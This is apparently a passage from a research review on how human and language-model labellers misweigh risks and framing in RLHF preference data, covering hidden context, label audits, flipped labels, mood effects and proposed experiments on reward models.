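Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels, and therefore the learned reward, but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include who the labeller is, what instructions they had, and irrational habits of choice.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other outputs. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students about paying for college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poor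 students. The few poor students would benefit greatly from hearing about the grant, but their preferences count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

For risky outcomes, the same rule can protect against extreme reactions. Suppose 75 of 100 labellers judge a harm as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, and 25 are so frightened that they treat it as 100,000. A robot that used the average, 25,750, would be extremely timid. But in a comparison where the two groups disagree, the frightened minority loses by 75 votes to 25. Comparisons therefore limit the influence of a few people with extreme reactions, but they don't help when most labellers share the distortion.

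Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that hidden context is mostly harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to every output, since Borda count and average utility then produce the same ranking. Distorted probabilities do not meet this condition, because they affect risky outputs but not safe ones. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

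As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model explained 53 percent of the variation in scores when trained on both sets of labels together, compared with 89 and 77 percent for each set alone, so the method could detect the conflict. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, ranking outputs by the low end of their ranges cut the share of harmful answers ranked above safe ones from 25 to 13 percent in the best version.

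This method detects disagreement, so it misses a bias that all labellers share. If they all overweight a 1 percent risk to the same extent, their labels agree and the range stays narrow. Ranking by the low end of the range could make the problem worse. People probably differ more about frightening outputs than about dull ones, so the system would avoid frightening outputs both because labellers overweight the risk and because they disagree about it.

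Later work has mainly focused on how to combine the preferences of people who want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics behind the Borda result to Ernst Zermelo. They also point out that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces a different rule, which ranks outputs by how many of these majority votes they win. For a risky output, the votes of the 8 percent of labellers who chose the hall would then disappear from the data.

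The survey also reports that the average welfare lost under the standard method grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to β. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. Oko and colleagues take a more favourable view in a 2026 paper subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner", which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites. The survey's limits on welfare loss assume that each labeller's choices reflect that person's true utilities apart from random noise, so if labellers misweigh risk in the same way, that would add to any loss the limits describe.

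According to the survey, a developer with only one comparison from each person cannot tell a population that doesn't care from one split between strong opposing views, but two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types under fairly mild conditions. Two questions about the same harm at different probabilities could similarly show which labellers respond to the odds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes other models that give each labeller or type of question its own β, or each person a separate reward. A separate β cannot correct a reversed preference, for the reason the drivers showed, and a separate reward would reproduce that person's distortion.

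### When the reward model sees only text

In the derivation, the developer knew p but not H. A reward model for a chatbot has no separate variable for either. Any probability appears only as words in the answer, so what the model learns about a risk depends on how it uses those words. The table compares four ways of treating the bump, in seconds of delay.

| | Cost of a 1% risk | Cost of a 50% risk |
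|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with the true harm | 10 | 500 |
| The labeller, with γ = 0.61 | 79 | 450 |
| Expected-utility learner trained at 1% | 79 | 3,950 |
| Text model that reacts to the harm but not the number | 79 | 79 |

A flexible text model trained on answers with many different probabilities could learn the labeller's row. It would be too cautious about rare harms and nearly right about common ones, without the extreme caution of the robot at the doorway. A model that learned only to lower the score when an answer mentions a bump would make the opposite error at 50 percent, treating a serious risk far too lightly. The labels at 1 percent fit all three lower rows, so we cannot use them to predict how the reward model will behave when the odds change.

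Some evidence suggests that reward models may rely on the wrong words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of answers correlated with trained models' preferences at +0.36 on average, but with people's at −0.12. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39 percent of the tests. The study did not test stated risks, so it only suggests that a word like "stroke" might affect the score more than the number beside it.

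Many answers give no number, so the labeller must also guess the odds. *RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid this weakness of ordinary RLHF by simulating the consequences before asking for feedback. Suppose the real chance of harm is 1 percent but the labeller guesses 10 percent. The weight becomes w(0.10), or 0.19, and the harm looks 19 times as bad as it is. The tenfold error in the guess raises the weight less than tenfold because the curve is so flat. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models that infer what travellers want from the routes they take, warns more generally that a learned reward can absorb people's beliefs when the data omit something that affected their choices. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the corresponding point about preference labels, which record the preferred answer but not the reason for it.

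## Audits of annotation data, and an experiment for risky outcomes

A preference label records only the choice, so a single label isn't enough to tell whether the labeller had a settled view. Two studies from 2026 tested for settled views, one by comparing the scores that the same person gave to similar items, and the other by secretly swapping people's choices after they had made them.

### Scores that change when the item does not

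Ghafouri and colleagues audited two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful requests are. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36 percent) were.

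The PRISM figure includes many differences that are easy to justify. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt, and people can reasonably score different answers differently. The 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model are much better evidence of inconsistency, and the two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

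Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report. All 25 involved pleasantries or factual questions. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a view on the spot and so gave weight to different considerations each time. These are interpretations, since the scores alone cannot show what anyone was thinking. The researchers examined only pairs with large differences, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

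The PluriHarms pairs come closer to the framing experiments. They consist of seven pairs of prompts, each rated by nearly everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs to be the same request in different words:

| Subject of the request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
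| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app, they nearly cancelled out because some people rated the first wording much worse and others the second. But for the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. Collecting more ratings would therefore solve the problem for the app but not for the reactor.

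The reactor result looks like a framing effect on a frightening outcome, but it comes from one pair of prompts, and a single researcher judged the two requests equivalent. The first request was for a way to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second was for a way to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could reasonably think the first is more dangerous.

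### Filtering out inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

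A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings. The researchers used only themes in which the person had rated at least five prompts. They then split the raters at the median and treated the half above it as inconsistent raters to filter out.

The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract describes the full gap as the shift that filtering produces.

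Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their simulations, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most rated it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five raters came from the consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. They report no total for these counts, so it is unclear how the counts relate to the 18.6 percent. The verdict on prompts with ratings near 50 would also sometimes differ between two randomly chosen panels of five.

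A more serious drawback for anyone studying risk is that filtering by this ratio could keep raters who neglect probability and remove those who pay attention to it. Suppose five requests on the same theme range from almost certainly harmless to almost certainly disastrous. A careful rater might score them 5, 20, 45, 70 and 95, while someone who reacts only to the theme gives each of them 80. The second rater's scores have no variance within the theme, so that rater gets a perfect ratio of zero.

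Nobody has checked whether this happened in PluriHarms. It would fit the finding that the "consistent" raters saw more harm, but the researchers' view that these raters have more settled standards fits it too. Repeating identical items is a safer test, because a person who responds to the odds has no reason to answer the same item differently.

Developers probably can't avoid inconsistency by hiring different people, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. In the study's statistical model, the ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between people. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would produce a better reward model.

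### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected, and they had to justify it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead and described it as their choice.

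Participants failed to point out 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, 87 percent of swaps went unnoticed.

One of Wu's participants chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

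This does not mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after participants had chosen, and ordinary labelling has no such swap. The page also hid the other answer, so participants could notice the change only if they remembered which unfamiliar text they had preferred. Some participants gave explanations that matched their original choice, which suggests that they remembered more than they reported.

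The result is a better reason to distrust labellers' explanations. If people readily justify choices they didn't make, they may also invent reasons for choices they did make. A labeller who rejected a drug because they feared a stroke might later sincerely say that the answer was badly organised.

### Flipped labels and what accuracy can miss

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Using about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, Wu reversed a random fraction of the labels, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on comparisons with the original labels. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved for a small model when 16 percent of the labels were reversed, and for a larger model when 33 percent were. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranked as the labellers had, changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage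 points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed.

Much of this follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If a share p of labellers prefers answer A and a random fraction s of the labels is then reversed, the share recorded for A becomes:

q = p + s(1 − 2p)

Suppose 88 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a score difference of 2.0. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowers the recorded share to 80 percent and the difference to 1.4. Reversing 30 percent lowers them to 65 percent and 0.6. A still ranks first as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so it changes little as the scores move closer together.

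Lower scores can still matter when a reward model is used to choose answers. Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, and at 50 percent they were no better than one. However, the models trained on reversed labels still gave their picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like progress.

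A shared bias about risk could do more harm with fewer wrong labels. Suppose 2 percent of a developer's comparisons involve a rare, serious harm. As in the robot example, 73 percent of labellers would choose the riskier option if they weighed the harm correctly, but only 8 percent choose it. The bias then changes just 1.3 percent of all labels, but it reverses the ranking in each of these comparisons.

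Accuracy would drop by about 0.9 points when tested against correctly weighed labels, the same as in Wu's test with 10 percent of labels reversed. The drop would not show up in a test against new labels from the same workforce, because those labels contain the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stress, but it applies to any error that labellers share.

Wu also found that the effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on. Reversing the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs nearly eliminated the difference in scores, while reversing them on the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. Close pairs may be common in this dataset, since Wu's participants agreed with its existing labels only 56 percent of the time. A change of wording is also most likely to reverse the majority's choice in close pairs.

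### The labeller's mood

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that labellers under lasting stress will increasingly prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay practical advice. Their prediction is about emotional support, but stress might also change how labellers judge risks.

Their paper, dated 30 September 2026, contains no data. To test whether the preference grows with exposure to distressing material, researchers would need companies' records of who labelled what and when. The planned pilot study would instead measure the emotional style of an open model at three stages of training. It could show that the style changes with training, but not that labellers' stress caused the change.

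Better evidence that mood affects risky choices comes from Schulreich, Heussen and colleagues (2014), in *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*. Forty-one people came to a laboratory in Berlin four times, a week apart. At each visit, they heard happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing, and then chose between the same pairs of lotteries with money prizes. One randomly selected choice counted for real money.

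| Condition | Chose the riskier lottery | Estimate for the start of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Happy music | 47.4% | 50.5% |
| No music | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Random tones | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Sad music | 43.7% | 40.3% |

The differences disappeared by the end of each block of choices, about ten minutes after the music stopped. Participants' reported happiness had also stopped differing by then, which is consistent with an effect of mood.

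Schulreich and colleagues explained the choices with a version of Prelec's curve that has a second parameter, here written η:

w(p) = exp(−η(−ln p)^γ)

A higher η lowers the whole curve, which for a prize means a more pessimistic view of the chance of winning. η averaged 1.38 after sad music and 1.30 after happy music, while γ hardly changed. At these values, a 10 percent chance of the larger prize gets a weight of about 0.11 after sad music and 0.13 after happy music. Participants were therefore more pessimistic about all the odds after sad music, but no less sensitive to differences between them. This differs from the flattening that Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed for affect-rich outcomes.

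The experiment involved only gains, with probabilities from 10 to 90 percent, so it does not show how mood affects choices involving a 1 percent chance of serious harm. Its significance tests accounted for differences in people's usual appetite for risk but not in how they responded to the music. The tests may therefore overstate the strength of the evidence from more than 11,000 choices made by 41 people.

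Even at face value, the effect is small. If a whole team of labellers went from choosing the riskier option at the happy rate to choosing it at the sad rate, the fitted score of that option relative to the safer one would fall by about 0.15. The pooled result for the disease problem implies that rewording alone shifts the relative score by about 0.9.

*On the priming of risk preferences* (Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) tested a different method, priming, in larger experiments and found no systematic effect. Priming means bringing something to mind before a task to influence behaviour. Cohn and colleagues had earlier reported that financial professionals took less risk after imagining a stock market crash than after imagining a boom, and had attributed this to fear. The 2019 paper covered four experiments with 1,939 workers on Mechanical Turk.

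In the first experiment, 294 people imagined a crash or a boom and then decided how much money to put into a risky investment. The scenario made no difference to how much they invested, but it hadn't aroused much emotion either. The researchers then ran three more experiments with material meant to be more frightening. They still found no systematic effect on risk-taking, whether or not the material had changed people's emotions.

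In the experiments where priming had changed people's general mood, they did find that people who felt better took more risk. This agrees with the music experiment, though the correlation doesn't prove that mood caused the choices. The smallest groups had 143 people, which gave an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, so a single experiment could easily have missed a shift as small as the one after sad music. The investment in the first experiment also had even odds, so its result has little bearing on rare harms.

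Together, these experiments suggest that passing moods are a smaller problem for preference labels than wording is. They don't show how months of distressing work might affect the labels.

### A design for testing risky outcomes

None of these studies asked labellers to choose between answers that carried emotionally charged risks at stated odds. Most of the parts for such an experiment could come from these studies and the drug studies. The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have carried out.

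Working labellers would compare pairs of answers to medical questions, mixed in with their ordinary tasks. One answer recommends a quick treatment that may cause some harm, and the other a harmless treatment with a longer recovery. The researchers would vary the extra recovery time across items to find each labeller's switching point, the extra time at which the labeller starts to prefer the quick treatment.

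The first items concern harms that are certain to happen. Suppose a labeller would accept up to 1,000 hours of extra recovery, or about six weeks, to avoid a temporary loss of sight. The researchers then look for a harm that seems less frightening, such as a stubborn rash, that the labeller would accept the same maximum recovery time to avoid. The labeller also rates how upsetting each harm would be, to confirm that the loss of sight is more frightening.

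Using choices to match the harms avoids the main weakness of the drug studies, which relied on the prices people named. Both harms are also described in words, so McGraw and colleagues' distinction between money and things cannot explain a difference between them. Any curvature in how the labeller values time affects both harms equally. However, no rash is as bad as a stroke, so the method works only for fairly mild frightening harms, and applying the results to graver ones would be extrapolation.

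The main items vary three things:

- the harm, which is either frightening or dull
- its probability, which is 0.1, 1, 10, 50 or 100 percent
- the wording, which gives either the chance that the harm occurs or the chance that it doesn't

At 100 percent there is no sensible second wording, so the design has 18 conditions instead of 20. Each labeller should see only one wording, because in Bateman and colleagues' experiments the appeal of a small loss reversed once people could compare both versions of a bet.

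Showing one labeller several probabilities might also draw their attention to the numbers, so the researchers could use each person's first risky item to compare conditions between people, and the later items to trace how each person's labels change with probability.

### Telling weighting, neglect and noise apart

The switching points would show how labellers treat the odds. For a harm that is as bad as 1,000 hours of extra recovery, the three accounts predict these switching points in hours:

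| Chance of the harm | Correct weighing | Probability weighting (γ = 0.61) | Probability neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 39 | 368 |
| 1% | 10 | 79 | 368 |
| 10% | 100 | 190 | 368 |
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 368 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the limit of Prelec's formula as γ approaches 0. The exact number is arbitrary, since a labeller who neglects probability might instead have a constant switching point of 100 or 800 hours. As the risk rises from 0.1 to 50 percent, the switching point should stay the same if labellers neglect probability, and rise less than proportionally if they apply probability weighting.

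The researchers would compare the two harms to see whether emotion affects the labels. If fear lowers γ from 0.61 to 0.5, the switching point at a 1 percent chance would be 117 hours for the frightening harm and 79 hours for the dull one. At a 100 percent chance, the two switching points would still be equal. If both harms produce the same flattened curve, labellers misweigh risk but fear does not worsen the error. If both produce a flat line, people have trouble using probabilities when any outcome is described in words, as McGraw and colleagues' account would suggest.

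Random errors, by contrast, leave the switching point where it is but make choices on either side of it less consistent. To measure these errors, the researchers would repeat some items with only the order of the two answers changed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items between repeats.

If a labeller picks their favoured answer with probability q each time, independently, two answers agree with probability:

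q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement on 79 percent of repeats implies that the labeller picks the favoured answer about 88 percent of the time. Agreement near 50 percent means the choices are close to random. This calculation assumes that labellers don't remember their first answer and that the repeated items are about equally difficult.

Hard comparisons may make switching points drift toward the middle of the range, which could also look like neglect. If the recovery times always run from 1 to 1,000 hours, this drift would produce a similar switching point at every probability. The researchers could check for this by giving two groups different ranges. A real switching point would be the same in both groups, while one produced by drift would move with the range.

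Labellers might also doubt the stated odds, as Kube and colleagues' participants could reasonably do. After some of the choices, the researchers should ask labellers how likely the harm is for this user, on a scale fine enough for risks below 1 percent. If the wording changes this estimate, it affects what labellers believe about the risk as well as how they weigh it. The researchers could also run a first test of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, without deliberately distressing anyone, by asking labellers to rate their mood at the start of each session and recording the time of each label.

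### How many answers it would take

The simplest analysis compares the shares choosing the quick treatment in two conditions, p₁ and p₂. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Example | Answers per condition |
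|---|---|---|
| 39% against 61% | The two wordings of the joint-pain answer | about 80 |
| 50% against 60% | A moderate effect | about 385 |
| 47% against 51% | The kiss replication | about 2,450 |
| 43.7% against 47.4% | Sad and happy music | about 2,850 |

The experiment would need 6,930 answers, 385 in each of the 18 conditions. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per label, they would cost roughly $7,000 to $70,000, far less than the $500,000 he gives for a small commercial contract. Recruiting enough separate people would add to the cost.

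Testing the effect of feeling takes more data than comparing two conditions. The researchers need to know whether choices change more between 100 and 1 percent for the frightening harm than for the dull one, and that estimate includes random error from four conditions. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two changes takes about 785 independent answers per condition, or 3,140 in total.

Several answers from one person are not independent. If each labeller gives ten answers in a condition and the answers have a correlation of 0.1, the design-effect formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use gives 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The researchers would then need about 730 answers from 73 people to match 385 independent ones. This correction applies when different people see the two conditions, as with the wordings. When the same labeller answers at both probabilities, a positive correlation between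 the answers makes the comparison more precise.

### What labellers would stand by

To find out whether labellers regard overweighting as a mistake, the researchers could show each labeller two of their own choices that conflict under expected utility and ask whether they want to revise either one. Wu's experiment suggests that people may defend whichever answer they think they gave, so the follow-up should present both comparisons again without saying what the labeller chose before.

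With the labels, the researchers could also test whether a reward model's scores depend on the probability of a harm, which they could not do with choices alone. They could train a reward model on the answers that mention a 1 percent risk, then have it score otherwise identical answers that mention 0.1 or 50 percent. If the scores barely change, they depend on the named harm and not on the number, even if the labellers took the number into account. Training a second model on all the probabilities would show whether more varied labels correct this.

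## Language models as labellers of risky outcomes

A developer who worries that fear distorts human labels could have a language model make the comparisons instead. According to Lambert, AI feedback has become the default. Using a model removes the distortion only if the model weighs probabilities better than people do. A single model may supply every label in a dataset, so any bias in how it treats risk will affect all of them.

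### Frightening a model

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion changes how language models gamble. They used open models, most of them small: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion. They could compare answers with and without written reasoning because Qwen3 can do either and only one of the Olmo versions reasons.

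In the lottery task, the model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 percent chance of a larger prize. The gamble's expected value was 5 to 15 percent above or below the sure sum. For example, the model might choose between a sure $20 and a 40 percent chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average.

The researchers induced fear in two ways. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a frightened person. The other left the question alone and changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. From a collection of texts labelled by emotion, the researchers found a direction in these numbers that separates fearful text from neutral text. They then pushed the model that way at each word it wrote:

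new activations = old activations + strength × fear direction

With no emotion induced, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and its fitted weighting curve was almost the straight line w(p) = p. Under the fear prompt it almost never gambled, and the fitted curve fell so far below that line that even likely prizes got little weight. Changing the activations instead had a milder effect. The model gave small and moderate chances too little weight but weighted large ones almost correctly, and it still gambled more often when the gamble was better.

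The extreme curve under the fear prompt is less informative than it looks. The paper lists the odds only for the lotteries described above, and the best of those gambles was worth 15 percent more on average than the sure sum. If the curve rests on them, refusing every gamble shows only that the model gives each probability less than about 87 percent of its proper weight (1/1.15). It would refuse them all whether it treated a 70 percent chance as 60 percent or as 5 percent. The model may also have been following instructions instead of misjudging the odds. Tak and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which it notes that the user wants it to act afraid and works out what a frightened person would choose.

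The experiment tested the effect of mood rather than of affect-rich outcomes, because nothing in the lottery itself was frightening. The result resembles the one for sad music, which made people more pessimistic about winning. It can't show whether a model overweights a 1 percent chance of a stroke. Many conversations that models label contain messages from frightened users, but Tak and colleagues did not test whether such a message shifts a model's choices when nobody has told the model to act afraid.

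Reasoning made a large difference. With reasoning off, the models' choices often barely depended on whether the gamble was better or worse than the sure sum, which means a β close to zero in the Bradley-Terry model. In a separate test, the models chose between a 50 percent chance of a prize and an unknown chance of the same prize. The Olmo version without reasoning mostly chose according to the order of the options. Most of the other models almost always took the known odds, a much stronger preference than people usually show. A model with this preference might favour an answer that states a risk over one that leaves it unstated, whichever treatment is safer.

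### Gambles with stated payoffs

Larger models show the same divide. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with always taking the higher expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices correlated at 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

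Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that shift. The models, especially those that don't reason, also chose differently when they were given a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated odds. A model that labels a software agent's actions from logs of earlier runs similarly works from past outcomes instead of stated odds.

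We can learn little from the fitted weighting curves. GPT-5.1 had a γ of 0.81, which overweights small chances, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model had a γ of 1.16, which underweights them. Yet when combined with the other fitted values, both curves predict a choice of the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs. Three pairs are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

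Other studies disagree about whether models have a stable curve. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicted models' choices, including those of reasoning models, but that the scenario explained much of the variation. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that the theory fits some models and not others, and that some react more to losses and others more to gains. In the betting task of *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model distorted probabilities more than people did, but by treating low chances as even lower than they were. Labels from such a model would make the robot in the crowded hall take too many risks. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction designed for human labellers will suit a model, or that one model's correction will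 suit another.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested more recent models on gambles with even odds. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 percent when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat less consistent, taking it 84 and 11 percent of the time, respectively.

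The same researchers asked models how good or bad each gain or loss would feel. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated one amount at a time, they rated an amount ten times as large only about one and a half times as strongly. When they rated all the amounts together, they rated it seven to ten times as strongly. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices, so they are not evidence that feeling drives those choices. Some developers have models score answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs. If models rate harms the way they rated sums of money, such scores would barely separate a mild harm from a grave one.

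### The same risk in other words

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave the models four problems modelled on the disease problem, including one about a wildfire and one about a reserve fund. They wrote two versions of each problem, one describing what would be saved and the other what would be lost. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In some runs, they could open as many as four information cards about the options before answering.

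| Model | Chose the safe option, "saved" wording | Chose the safe option, "lost" wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, every gap was larger than the 22 points in the pooled human results for the disease problem. If GPT-4o-mini's choices were used as preference labels, changing the wording would lower the safe option's fitted score relative to the gamble from +1.6 to −1.2, about three times the shift for people. The cards narrowed the gap for most models. However, most of the cards counted against the gamble and so favoured the safe option under either wording, which means the narrower gap doesn't show that more information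 removes framing effects.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied models' advice, which is closer to the answers that labellers see. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions, and gave either the chance of success ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or the equivalent chance of failure. Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain". Switching between the two descriptions changed the recommendation in 32 percent of cases, but reversed it between for and against in fewer than 1 percent. Three of the models also answered reworded versions of some scenarios several times. A model's answers to the same scenario differed 7 percent of the time when the versions described the chance in the same way, and 34 percent when one gave the chance of success and the other the chance of failure.

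Of the 2,153 changes, 92 percent went from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the wording mentioned failure. This wording made the models more cautious, whereas the "lost" wording in Chandramouli and Gernand's problems made models gamble. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues reworded only the risky action, while Chandramouli and Gernand reworded both options. The human experiments led to the same two predictions for the two wordings of the joint-pain answer. A model labeller may therefore reproduce the framing effects that a developer hoped to avoid by not using people.

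Reasoning did not prevent this. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed in 33 percent, although it was nearly immune to what Ge and colleagues call framing. The results differ partly because Ge and colleagues turned prizes into losses of the same size, which changes the outcomes as well as the words. Their gambles also stated every payoff, so a model could calculate the answer. A model can't calculate whether a 60 percent chance of recovery justifies an operation without first deciding how bad a failed operation would be. Most risky comparisons in preference labelling require this kind of judgement, so the good results on money gambles probably make models look like better labellers than they are.

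The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026. The results for older and smaller models still matter because a developer who wants millions of labels may choose a cheaper model.

### Whether training changes attitudes to risk

If preference training passes on people's distortions, a model's attitude to risk should shift during that training. Ge and colleagues looked for this shift in Olmo 3, whose developers released copies of the model from successive training stages. The first stage trains the model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it on preference labels without a separate reward model, and the last uses reinforcement learning. For the version that doesn't reason, γ was 0.80 after the first stage and 0.81 after each of the others. The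 researchers found no systematic effect of the later stages in any version.

This is weak evidence that preference training is harmless. The estimates come from the same three pairs of gambles, which could not distinguish an overweighting curve from an underweighting one. The models would also have learned little about risk if the preference data contained few risky comparisons. By contrast, models trained for mathematical reasoning chose by expected value far more consistently than their counterparts without that training.

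Marks and Vollberg's results are a further hint that some tendencies come from the original training text. Most of their models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, and so did a version of Llama 3.1 with no preference training. They call that result preliminary, and it concerns ratings rather than choices.

### Scoring one answer at several odds

The money gambles, the framing problems and the advice scenarios all used chances of 10 percent or more, but the largest distortions in people's labels should come from much rarer harms. The experiment proposed for human labellers could also be run on models to test these rarer harms. At less than a cent per label, its 6,930 answers would cost under $70, and each question could go to the model in a fresh conversation so that earlier questions wouldn't influence later answers. However, repeated answers from one model would describe only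 that model.

A reward model needs a different test, because it gives scores and makes no choices. The test below is a proposal. It reverses the method of Zhang and colleagues, who held the probability fixed and changed the wording. Here the wording stays fixed and only the stated probability changes:

- "This medicine should relieve most of the pain. 1% of people who take it have a severe allergic reaction."
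- "This medicine should relieve most of the pain. 10% of people who take it have a severe allergic reaction."

A third version gives the chance as 0.1 percent. The researchers then write a vivid set, which adds that the throat swells and the person fights for breath, and a plain set, which adds an equally long but dull detail about how doctors record the reaction. They score every version as a reply to the same question and repeat this for many medicines and harms.

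If a reward model has learned its labellers' values under the Bradley-Terry model, its score should fall in proportion to the weight that the labellers give the harm. Suppose that a certain reaction would lower the score by 10 points. The score should then fall as follows:

| Change in the stated chance | Correct weighing | γ = 0.61 | γ = 0.5 | Number ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
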